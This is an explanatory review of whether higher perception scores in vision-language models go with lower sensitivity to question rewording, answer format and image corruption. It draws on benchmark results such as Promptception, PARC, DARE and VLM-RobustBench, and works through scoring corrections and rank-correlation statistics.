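# Do better perception scores in vision-language models predict lower sensitivity to question format and image shift?

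## What are a perception score, format sensitivity and image covariate shift?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Researchers rank VLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of these questions test perception, which is the ability to recognise what an image shows, such as an animal, lettering or a colour. A model's perception score is its average result on these perception questions.

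A high perception score would be more useful if it also meant that the model's results changed little when someone changed the question's format or blurred or redrew the image. *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of computer-generated images, reported that high scores and this kind of stability do not go together, and REVAL, a later benchmark, repeated the claim in 2025. Testing the claim requires exact definitions of "score", "sensitivity" and "predict", each of which researchers measure in more than one way.

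### From image to scored answer

Most current VLMs consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a backbone, which is a language model originally trained only on text. The input might be, for example, a photograph of a sparrow on a branch and a question about the bird.

The visual encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common patch-based design, in which the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, converts each patch into a vector, and then updates every vector using all the others. With patches of that size, a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 vectors. After the update, the vector for a patch of brown feathers also carries information about the beak and the branch.

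The connector converts these vectors into a form that the backbone can use. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes encoding and conversion as Z = g(X) and H = P(Z), where X is the image, g the encoder, Z the patch features, P the connector and H the vectors that enter the backbone alongside the words of the question. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly released model, the connector is a small neural network between the RICE-ViT encoder and the Qwen3 backbone. Other designs first compress the image into a smaller set of vectors, or add layers inside the backbone that use the image directly.

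The backbone then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Vo's notation, the probability of an answer t₁ … tₙ given the visual vectors v is the product of p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, v), so each token depends on the image and on all the text before it. Because the backbone learned from text before it was connected to an encoder, a bias towards "yes" or option A can come from that text training alone.

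The model outputs a string such as "The answer is (B)", which evaluators then have to score. Zhang and colleagues search the output for an option letter. If they find none, they choose the option whose text needs the fewest single-character edits to match the output. Another method is to skip the generated text and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *ReForm-Eval* (2023) tested 16 models both ways. On coarse perception questions, one version of LLaVA scored 28.7% from its generated answers and 61.0% from option probabilities, while a version of BLIP-2 scored 69.4% and 60.7%. Changing the method therefore reduced the gap between these two models from 41 points to less than one.

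### One fact in three formats

The question format is the form in which the model has to answer. The same fact about the sparrow fits at least three:

| Format | Question | Right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which bird is on the branch? (A) robin (B) sparrow (C) crow (D) parrot | B | 25% |
| True-or-false | The bird on the branch is a sparrow. | True | 50% |
| Free-form | Describe the bird in this picture. | Any text that identifies a sparrow | No fixed level |

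A person who recognises the bird will get all three right, but a VLM may not. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model XComposer-VL identified the sparrow in a picture under multiple choice but missed it under true-or-false. Format sensitivity is the size of such differences over many questions. Even a steady model should show some difference, because the tasks are not equally hard. Multiple choice only requires the model to rank "sparrow" above three other options, while true-or-false requires it to decide whether the evidence for a sparrow is good enough. Rewording the question or shuffling its options is a milder change that keeps the same format.

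Raw percentages from different formats are not comparable, because guessing earns 50% in one and 25% in another. The usual remedy rescales a score S so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 100:

corrected score = 100 × (S − chance) / (100 − chance)

A model that scores 70% in both formats has a corrected score of 100 × 45/75 = 60 on multiple choice and 100 × 20/50 = 40 on true-or-false, a gap of 20 points. A model that scores 70% on multiple choice and 80% on true-or-false has a corrected score of 60 on both.

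If a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, the formula's corrected score is exactly the share it knows. But real models do not guess evenly, and answer keys are not always balanced. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on multiple-choice questions about tissue slides and found that always choosing the most frequent correct letter would score 40.7%. On a four-option test with that key, this strategy would get a corrected score of 21 without any knowledge of the slides.

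Free-form answers can't be corrected for guessing. In Dysca, the model writes a description of a picture, and software measures how similar the description is to the prompt that generated the picture. This similarity score has no guessing rate. Dysca's measure of format sensitivity compares only the two closed formats.

### When a changed image is a covariate shift

Covariate shift is a term from statistics, where "covariate" means an input variable. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) cites work by Shimodaira from 2000 as an early source. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines covariate shift as a difference between training and test in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of correct outputs given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. This second distribution describes the task itself. The textbook *Dive into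 Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons, which look different but have the same correct labels.

A VLM takes an image and a text as input, and an image covariate shift changes only the image. Evaluators seldom know which images a model was trained on, so they adapt the definition to compare two test conditions, such as clean and blurred images, instead of training and test data. They also usually require each question to have the same correct answer before and after the change, which is stricter than requiring equal distributions.

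Style, blur and resampling can all meet this condition. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to images from two question sets. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, a strong cut in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine models by 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which distorts an image locally as patterned glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points, though a person would still find the picture easy to read. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion.

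Whether an alteration counts as image covariate shift depends on the question as well as the picture. If a grey block covers the sparrow, the image no longer shows which bird it was, so a changed answer isn't an error. Inverting the colours doesn't affect the right answer to "Is there a bird?", but it does change the answer to "What colour is it?". A mirror image reverses the answer to "Which way is it facing?". Even a change of style doesn't count when the question is about style, as in style recognition, one of Dysca's 20 subtasks. Saxena and colleagues include flips, colour inversion and masks among their alterations, and turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points. Part of that loss may come from questions whose right answer changed or disappeared. To avoid this problem in Dysca, Zhang and colleagues removed the corruptions under which people could no longer judge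 a picture's style and content.

Changing the question format changes the set of possible answers, for example from letters such as B to words such as "true", so it is not covariate shift. Format sensitivity and sensitivity to image shift are therefore separate properties, and a model could have one without the other.

### Drop, spread and consistency

The simplest measure of stability is the drop in average accuracy from clean images to altered ones. An evaluator who tests many alterations can report the average drop or the largest. Saxena and colleagues also count how many of their 133 settings (most alterations come in three strengths) lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, 13 settings (9.8%) did.

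A drop in accuracy can only be measured from a baseline, and some comparisons don't have one. None of Dysca's 51 image styles is the natural starting point, and neither multiple choice nor true-or-false is the "clean" format. For these comparisons, the spread of accuracy across conditions is a more suitable measure, given as either the standard deviation or its square, the variance. Dysca's two sensitivity measures are variances, so they grow with the square of the differences in accuracy. With two formats, the variance is the square of half the gap, so a gap of 20 points gives a variance of 100 and a gap of 40 points gives 400.

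Drop and spread both compare averages. Consistency compares answers one at a time, and asks how often the model gives the same answer to equivalent inputs. The two can come apart completely, as ten questions are enough to show:

| Questions | Clean image | Blurred image | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | no |
| 5–7 | right | wrong | yes |
| 8–10 | wrong | right | yes |

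The model answers seven of ten questions correctly in both conditions, so its drop and spread are both zero, even though six of its answers changed.

Real results are less extreme but have the same shape. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted images sideways or vertically by a few pixels and compared 27,944 pairs of answers from the small model Qwen3-VL-2B. In 694 pairs a right answer became wrong and in 618 a wrong answer became right. The net loss is 76 answers, or 0.3 percentage points, while about 6% of all answers changed. (The remaining changes went from one wrong answer to another, which leaves no mark on accuracy in either direction.)

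Rewording questions can also change many answers with little effect on accuracy. In the pathology study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, paraphrasing questions produced no detectable change in accuracy for any of four systems, but between 8% and 23% of answers changed. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model InternVL changed 37.6% of its answers when questions about breast density were reworded, while its accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

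Consistency figures also depend on what one counts. Across all their image changes, Wani and colleagues found that 7.9% of altered images led to a new answer, but 37.6% of the original images had at least one altered version that did. The second figure grows with the number of alterations one tries. ReForm-Eval measures consistency over repeated trials by the entropy of a model's answers to one question under different instructions and option orders. The entropy is zero if every trial gives the same answer and rises as the answers vary more.

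A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that always answers "A" to a fixed list of options is perfectly consistent under any change to the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, asked models opposite questions about the same picture, such as whether two things are the same and whether they are different. Claude models gave logically consistent answers to 86–89% of these pairs, but in 27–30% of all pairs the answers were consistent and wrong.

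The probabilities a model gives to each option can change even when its answer doesn't. Sui, Li and colleagues tracked these probabilities in 13 VLMs in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025). If the right option's probability fell from 90% to 40% but was still the highest, all three measures above would show perfect stability. They also found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making these probabilities less reliable.

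### What "predict" means

Perception scores predict stability if, across a group of models, those with higher scores tend to have lower sensitivity. This can be true even if improving one model's perception would not make that model more stable. The natural test is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so it works whether sensitivity is reported as a variance, a drop in performance or a percentage of changed answers.

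Spearman's rho is the standard choice. One ranks the models by score and again by sensitivity, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n models without ties. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models have perception scores of 80, 75, 70, 60 and 55, and change 5%, 9%, 7%, 12% and 15% of their answers. Ranked from highest to lowest, they stand 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on score and 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 on sensitivity. The squared differences add up to 38, and rho is −0.9.

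A negative rho between perception score and sensitivity supports the idea that models with better perception are more stable. If a study measures consistency instead of sensitivity, the same finding appears as a positive rho, because higher consistency means more stability.

With few models, rho can easily be large by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, all equally likely if score and sensitivity are independent. In 28 of these orders (23%), rho is above 0.6 or below −0.6, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use in *Dysca* for a significant correlation. Adding models reduces the role of chance, but slowly. With 26 unrelated models, the number in *Dysca*, an observed rho of −0.4 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.

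Many of the models are also related. Twelve of Dysca's 26 models share one visual encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G, and six use a version of Vicuna as their backbone. The nine models in the main comparison by Saxena and colleagues come from only four families. If one family combines high scores with steady answers, each member counts as separate evidence, although one decision about training data may have produced both traits in all of them. The number of independent observations is then smaller than n, and the uncertainty about rho is wider than any formula based on n would suggest.

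## Do higher-scoring models change less when the question is reworded or reformatted?

Three studies from 2025, with ten, 22 and four models, allow a direct test of whether the best models change least when given the same questions in several versions. Between them, the studies vary the instruction that comes with a question, the question itself, the answer options, and the required answer format. A model can be steady under one of these changes and fail completely under another, so this section takes them one at a time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but the relation between score and steadiness is still informative.

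### Rewording the instruction

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts for multiple-choice questions on eight open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the prompts kept the picture, the question and the content of the options the same but changed the surrounding text. Some only replaced "A." with "(A)". Others misspelt the instruction, laid the question out as computer code, promised a $100 tip, or told the model to act as a careless student.

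The main result is that small changes in phrasing can move accuracy by up to 15%, and that the proprietary models are more sensitive than the open ones. The 15% figure comes from comparing five ways of requesting the answer letter. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to give only the letter and 66.2% when asked to put the letter on the last line. Other prompts had much larger effects. The careless-student prompt lowered Gemini's score from 58.3% to 18.3% on the same questions.

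Ismithdeen and colleagues list the accuracy of every model under every prompt, so readers can check the result model by model. The table below shows the results for MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about single images. Two of its six areas are perception and the rest are reasoning, mathematics and science, so the score measures more than perception. Typical accuracy is the mean after dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the results. The range is the best result minus the worst, in percentage points.

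| Model | Typical accuracy (%) | Range, all 59 image prompts | Range without six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.2 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.6 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.5 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.5 | 36.5 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.3 | 43.0 | 6.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 53.2 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.8 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
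| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 43.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

With all prompts included, the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini, have the widest score ranges, but this depends on six prompts that change the task as well as the wording. One tells the model to act as a careless student, and it seems odd to count careless mistakes against a model that was following that instruction. The other five let the model reason before it answers. They raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% with the simplest prompt to 62.3–64.8%, and Gemini's from 51.5% to 60.9–63.1%. Without these six prompts, Gemini's range is about the same as that of InternVL2.5-38B. GPT-4o still varies more than most open models, but far less than two of them.

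Many of the prompts also came in two versions, because Ismithdeen and colleagues had noticed that open and proprietary models did best with different answer instructions. The open models' version of "think step by step" ended by telling them to respond only with the letter, which left no room to write out any steps. The proprietary models could write what they liked as long as the last line held the answer. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the five reasoning prompts only asks for a last line with the letter, and it raised no open model by more than 1.2 points on MMStar. GPT-4o and Gemini were probably also better at using the extra room.

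Ismithdeen and colleagues partly address this objection. They sorted the prompts into encouraging, neutral and misleading ones and found the same trend in model sensitivity within each group. But their neutral group includes the last-line prompt. A stricter comparison uses only the seven prompts that keep the instruction's wording and change the option labels, the headings or the instruction's position. On these, the divide between open and proprietary models disappears, with ranges of 1.2 points for InternVL2.5-8B, 2.4 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Gemini and 3.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

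The open models often get their worst results because they fail to produce a usable answer. Under several prompts, InternVL2.5-1B copied out the placeholder "$LETTER" instead of writing A, B, C or D. Molmo-7B lost 20.5 points when a stray "(A/A/A/A)" followed the instruction, because it repeated the string. It lost 21.8 points when the prompt added options such as "Not sure", which it chose. These weaknesses matter to users, but they reveal little about whether the model perceived the image differently.

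Over all 59 prompts, the rank correlation between typical accuracy and range is −0.30, so the better models vary slightly less. Dropping the careless-student prompt makes it −0.46, and dropping all six prompts makes it about −0.7. On the seven layout prompts it is −0.38. With ten unrelated models, chance alone would take the correlation beyond 0.65 in either direction about one time in twenty, so only the −0.7 would stand out. But that value depends on leaving out prompts after seeing their effect, and three of the ten models come from one family.

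Still, the more accurate models tend to be more stable in each comparison, though there are fairly large exceptions. Llama-3.2-11B has the second-lowest accuracy but one of the narrowest ranges, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B is more stable than the more accurate InternVL2.5-38B.

Changed answers can also cancel out, as they did in the pathology study described earlier, so many individual answers may have changed despite the narrow ranges in the table.

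### Rewording the question

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, used a language model, LLaMA3-70B, to turn each question into an instruction, shorten it, or make it wordier. The short version of "Which animal has longer fur?" was "Which fur is longer?" They tested 22 models from seven families on MMBench and six other datasets in which the model gets two pictures side by side and picks the one that fits a description.

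These rewordings are three of their eleven variations. Three more change the meaning of the question, for example by inserting "not" or replacing "longer" with "shorter", so the right answer changes too. The other five alter the pictures. Some of these, such as blur, keep the right answer the same, and others, such as swapping the two pictures, reverse it.

Rewording the questions lowered accuracy modestly on average. After correction for guessing, accuracy across all models and datasets was 49 on the original questions, 46 on the instruction versions, 45 on the short versions and 42 on the wordy versions. Replacing a word with its antonym, which changes the question's meaning, lowered accuracy much more, to 24.

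To rank the models, Schmalfuss and colleagues combine accuracy with certainty. Certainty depends on how many options remain plausible to the model. A procedure called conformal prediction uses the model's option probabilities to form a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, here at least 90%. If P is the number of options and C the number in this set, then

certainty = 1 − (C − 1) / (P − 1)

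With four options, certainty is 1 if one remains in the set, two thirds if two remain, and 0 if all four do. The reliability score is then

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

Reliability runs from −1, for a model that is certain and always wrong, to 1, for a model that is certain and always right. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a certainty of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.3.

The formula gives 0 at an accuracy of one half, which is chance level only when there are two options. Otherwise, the calibration step first raises accuracy to the power m = log 2 / log (1/chance), which moves chance level to one half. On MMBench, where chance is 0.27, m is about 0.53. An accuracy of 0.8 becomes 0.89, and the example model's reliability rises from 0.3 to 0.39.

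Correcting for chance can reverse a conclusion. In the raw MMBench results, models score higher on questions with an added "not" than on the originals. But the negation makes guessing easier, because a question with one right answer among three options, for example, now has two. After Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this, the models do worse on the negated questions. They also do worse on negated questions in a two-option dataset, where negation doesn't change the chance of guessing correctly.

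The two largest InternVL2 models have the highest reliability, at 0.40 (40B) and 0.38 (26B), followed by LLaVA-1.6 34B at 0.33. InternVL2-1B scores only 0.09, third from the bottom, although the family is reputed to be the steadiest. Larger models usually do better than smaller ones in the same family, but size explains less across families, since InternVL2-2B (0.17) nearly equals LLaVA-1.5 13B (0.18).

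Schmalfuss and colleagues think training data is a more likely cause of the differences between model families than image resolution. InternVL2's resolution might have given it an advantage, but the differences persist when only the wording changes, and resolution shouldn't matter much in that case.

Across the 22 models, reliability has a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, which is expected because accuracy is one of the two factors in the reliability formula. The consistency score is more informative because it ignores whether answers are right, and its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.95. When an alteration changes the right answer, a model counts as consistent if its own answer changes too. CogVLM2 is one of the few models that don't fit the pattern. It has the same corrected accuracy as CogVLM Chat (0.49) but lower consistency (0.50 compared with 0.58).

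This correlation is much higher than the one in *Promptception* and covers more models, but it is weaker evidence that better models are steadier than it first appears. The averages behind it mix all eleven variations, including questions with an added "not". On those questions, a model counts as consistent when it changes its answer, which requires understanding the negation. A model that understands negation will score higher on both accuracy and consistency, which reflects comprehension more than resistance to irrelevant changes. The accuracy figures also include the altered questions, so they aren't an independent score that could predict what happens after a change. And if a model answers both the original and reworded versions of a question correctly, its answers always agree, so accuracy and consistency are linked to some extent for any model.

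So the correlation of 0.95 probably overstates how well a score on ordinary questions would predict stability under rewording. Still, the correlation makes a general trade-off between accuracy and stability unlikely, at least among these models, as Schmalfuss and colleagues also conclude.

### Changing the answer options

The answer options in a multiple-choice question can change while the question and instruction stay the same. For *DARE*, Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2025) asked people to write up to four right and four wrong answers to each question. From these they drew three sets of four options, each with one right answer. In their strictest test, a model passes a question only if it chooses correctly from all three sets. They describe the share of questions a model passes as an approximation of its worst-case performance.

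The four models tested were GPT-4, Gemini Flash, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2. The questions require more than recognition. A model might have to count only the people who are sitting, work out where one object is relative to another, or identify how a culture uses the thing in the picture.

The table below averages the results for counting, spatial order and culture. It leaves out a category that Sterz and colleagues built from mistakes made by GPT-4 and Gemini, because they warn against using it to compare those two with other models. "Loss" is the model's accuracy on one set of options minus the share of questions it answers correctly with all three sets, in percentage points. The models answered once in plain text and once in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs.

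| Model | Accuracy, text (%) | Loss, text | Accuracy, JSON (%) | Loss, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 70.2 | 26.6 | 75.3 | 17.6 |
| Idefics2 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 59.9 | 13.2 | 62.9 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 58.2 | 23.5 | 46.0 | 22.4 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy in both plain text and JSON. It loses twice as many points as GPT-4 in plain text but slightly fewer in JSON, so which of the two is steadier depends on the answer format. This is partly due to an odd result on counting questions, where GPT-4 lost 1.5 points in text and 29.2 in JSON. Without counting questions, GPT-4 still loses fewer points than Gemini in text (19 against 30).

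Some loss is unavoidable under a rule that requires three right answers out of three. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 70% of the time would pass only 34% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), a loss of 36 points. Gemini passed 44% in text, so its errors tended to fall on the same questions, as expected if some questions were too hard for it. Under the same assumption of random errors, a model right 90% of the time would lose only 17 points, so part of any advantage that a very accurate model has on this measure comes from the arithmetic.

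The counting questions are the cleanest test because the right number stays the same and only its phrasing changes, say from "3" to "there are 3". In text, LLaVA still lost 32.4 points, Idefics2 26.0 and Gemini 20.8. In the other two categories, a new set may contain a different right answer, such as the spoon's position relative to the plate instead of the cup. The model then has to work out something new from the picture, so a failure isn't necessarily a sign of instability.

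The position of the right answer also matters. In the six two-picture datasets of Schmalfuss and colleagues, swapping the pictures changes every right answer from "left" to "right" or the reverse. Average reliability rose slightly after the swap, from 0.26 to 0.29, but corrected consistency was only 0.46, compared with 0.78 after turning the question into an instruction. Many models kept the same answer after the swap, and average reliability barely reflects this.

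In a related test, *Promptception* used a prompt stating that option C had been the answer to 70% of similar questions, a claim unrelated to the picture. Compared with the simplest prompt, it lowered InternVL2.5-8B's score by 4.4 points on MMStar and 8.6 on MMMU-Pro. The more accurate InternVL2.5-38B lost 3.6 and 2.6 points. As before, the proprietary model, GPT-4o, was less sensitive and gained slightly on both, although its version of the prompt again allowed reasoning.

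### Changing the output format

When Sterz and colleagues asked Idefics2 to put the answer letter into JSON, it never managed to, and its accuracy fell to 0% in all five categories, as the table above shows. This change in output format has nothing to do with seeing, and the model averaged 61% over the same categories in plain text.

In another test, which used three differently worded instructions and plain-text answers, Idefics2's accuracy had an average standard deviation of about 3 points, the same as GPT-4's. The figure was about 5 for LLaVA and nearly 6 for Gemini, which was again the most accurate. The table shows zero loss for Idefics2 only because it had no correct answers to begin with. It would tie for the best of the four models on resistance to rewording but rank last on resistance to a new output format.

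Sterz and colleagues attribute the failure to training. LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2 were trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they tended to do so whatever format the prompt specified. Both scored zero in three other formats: a comma-separated table, a list of the wrong options, and any English word that begins with the right letter. GPT-4 did best with the comma-separated table in three of five categories, while Gemini did poorly with it. GPT-4 and Gemini both lost accuracy on the other two formats.

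Software that reads the answers can introduce errors. Sterz and colleagues checked 50 plain-text answers that the software had marked wrong and found that three were right, which is too few to explain why Gemini scored higher with JSON than with plain text.

When questions could have anywhere from zero to four correct options, Idefics2 scored 100% in JSON on those with no correct option and 0% on all the others. Presumably the software counted unreadable answers as selecting no options.

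These results help explain a contradiction between the studies. The 2024 preprint of *DARE* concluded that open models were less robust than closed ones, while Ismithdeen and colleagues concluded that open models were steadier. The two studies tested different abilities, and following instructions closely could produce both results. It lets GPT-4 answer in JSON, but it also makes GPT-4o perform badly when a prompt tells it to be careless. If so, a single prompt-sensitivity score would hide the difference, and neither result is much evidence of how well a model perceives images.

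For the claim about perception scores, the most relevant format change is from multiple choice to true-or-false or a free answer, since Dysca's own measure, SQ, compares the first two. *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes ConBench, a 2024 benchmark, as a test of whether models give the same answer when asked about one fact in several of these formats. It reports that models often contradict themselves when the number of possible answers changes, even after answering correctly in one format. This finding doesn't show whether more accurate models contradict themselves less often.

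If a test switches the answer format to JSON, for example, a model that can't write JSON will fail on every picture. ConBench avoids this problem by using answers that most models can give, such as "yes", "B" or "a sparrow". If those answers conflict, the cause is more likely to be how the model uses visual information than whether it can produce the format.

Some benchmarks now report agreement between answers as well as accuracy, as *MM-R³* (2024) did for changes to both text and images. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) introduces ConVBench, which pairs each image with two logically equivalent questions on tasks such as complex counting and spatial reasoning. The paper also trains a model with separate rewards for accuracy and consistency, which makes sense if training for accuracy alone leaves some avoidable contradictions.

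## Do higher-scoring models lose less when the image is degraded or restyled?

In most of the tests below, models rank in roughly the same order on altered images as on ordinary ones. Whether higher-scoring models also lose less depends on the questions asked, and the evidence is weak in both directions. A model can lose more points than another and still score higher on the altered images. If blur lowers one model's score from 90% to 75% and another's from 80% to 70%, the first loses 15 points and the second only 10, but the first is still the better choice for blurred photographs. Researchers use the word "robust" both for scoring higher on altered images and for losing less, which makes their findings look more contradictory than they are.

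### What damages accuracy

The most detailed evidence comes from Saxena and colleagues, who tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main comparison covers the nine models that answer directly. The other two are "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning before answering.

Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, about a fifth of each set, under all 133 image settings. The question wording and answer format stayed fixed. MMBench is closer to a perception test, since many of MMMU-Pro's ten-option questions depend on subject knowledge.

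The earlier comparison of mild glass blur with a strong cut in brightness showed that how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much a model's score drops. On MMBench, mild glass blur even lowers scores more than strong glass blur does. The InternVL models lose 9.8 points with the mild version and 7.1 with the strong one. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible blocks in a picture, lowers the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

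The largest losses come from the strongest upsampling, which resamples the picture by a factor of six and lowers scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. Strong elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture, lowers scores by 23 to 29 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the visual encoder is responsible, because these alterations disturb what each image patch contains, while changes in brightness or compression leave the layout intact. They did not test this hypothesis.

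Part of the loss may again come from questions whose correct answer changed with the image. Among MMBench categories, questions about image style have the largest average loss, at 5.3 points.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Models can answer many benchmark questions without looking. To find out how many, Saxena and colleagues removed the images and asked the questions again. They define visual gain (VG) as the difference this makes:

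VG = accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images

Relative corruption error (RCE) then expresses the loss from an alteration as a share of that gain:

RCE = 100% × (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / VG

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scores 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% with no image, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. The RCE is 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%, so the model still gets a little over a third of the benefit of a clean image from the degraded one.

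At an RCE of 100%, the image no longer helps the model, and above 100% the model would do better without it. Qwen3-VL-4B exceeds 100% on MMMU-Pro, where its visual gain is only 7.1 points and strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion each lower its score by 7.4 points. On MMBench, where its visual gain is 48.2 points, the same loss would be an RCE of 15%.

The average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a small loss in points on MMMU-Pro is a large percentage of the gain. The table below therefore also gives the loss in points, which is a model's mean RCE over the 133 settings multiplied by its visual gain.

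| Model | MMBench: clean (%) | Mean loss (points) | Mean RCE (%) | MMMU-Pro: clean (%) | Mean loss (points) | Mean RCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 40.7 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 35.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 41.0 | 2.3 | 16.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 31.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
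| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 31.5 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 37.3 | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 33.0 | 2.6 | 24.2 |

### The sign depends on the benchmark

Saxena and colleagues don't report the correlation between clean accuracy and loss, but it can be calculated from their figures. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and mean RCE is −0.54 on MMBench and +0.60 on MMMU-Pro, so higher-scoring models tend to lose less on MMBench and more on MMMU-Pro. The correlations with the loss in points are almost the same (−0.51 and +0.60), so the reversal isn't caused by RCE's division by visual gain.

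The reversal comes more from differences in which models score well than from differences in which ones are fragile. The rankings by clean score on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of only 0.14. InternVL3.5-14B, for instance, comes first on MMMU-Pro and seventh on MMBench. The rankings by mean RCE agree better, with a correlation of 0.55. With one exception, the InternVL models lose a fairly large share of their visual gain on both benchmarks, but they have some of the highest scores only on MMMU-Pro.

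With nine unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about 0.7 in either direction one time in twenty, so neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.2 for MMBench and from −0.1 to 0.9 for MMMU-Pro. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the models come from only four families. Leaving out Qwen3-VL-30B weakens the MMBench correlation to −0.35. Leaving out Gemma, which has a low score and the largest loss, strengthens the MMMU-Pro correlation to 0.81.

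The question samples are also small. On MMBench, all nine clean scores lie within 5.4 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about one point. A single question separates Molmo2-4B from the two models just below it. On MMMU-Pro, the standard error is at least two points. The MMMU-Pro sample may be smaller than 532 questions, because no number of correct answers out of 532 gives 31.5% or 40.7%, two of the published scores. A sample of 324 would fit all nine clean scores.

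Noise of this kind also biases the correlation upwards. A model that scores too high on the clean images by chance looks more accurate than it is and appears to lose more when the images change. One that scores too low by chance looks weaker and steadier than it is. This may have happened with Qwen3-VL-4B, because 74% of the alterations raised its MMMU-Pro score above the clean result. Saxena and colleagues take its negative RCE as confirmation that the model hardly uses the images on that benchmark. Its low visual gain supports this reading, but the average improvement is only half a point, or two or three questions, so a chance low score on the clean images would be enough to explain it.

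Taking the score from one benchmark and the loss from the other avoids this bias. Clean accuracy on MMBench has a correlation of −0.14 with mean RCE on MMMU-Pro. So among these nine models, a better perception score barely predicts how much performance drops on a different kind of question when the images are damaged.

A model's clean score predicts its rank on altered images much better than it predicts how much accuracy the model will lose. Subtracting the mean loss from each clean score gives the average accuracy on altered images, and the ranking by that accuracy correlates with the clean ranking at 0.85 on MMBench and 0.88 on MMMU-Pro. The rankings are similar because the models' clean scores differ by 5 to 11 points, while their average losses differ by only 2 to 3.

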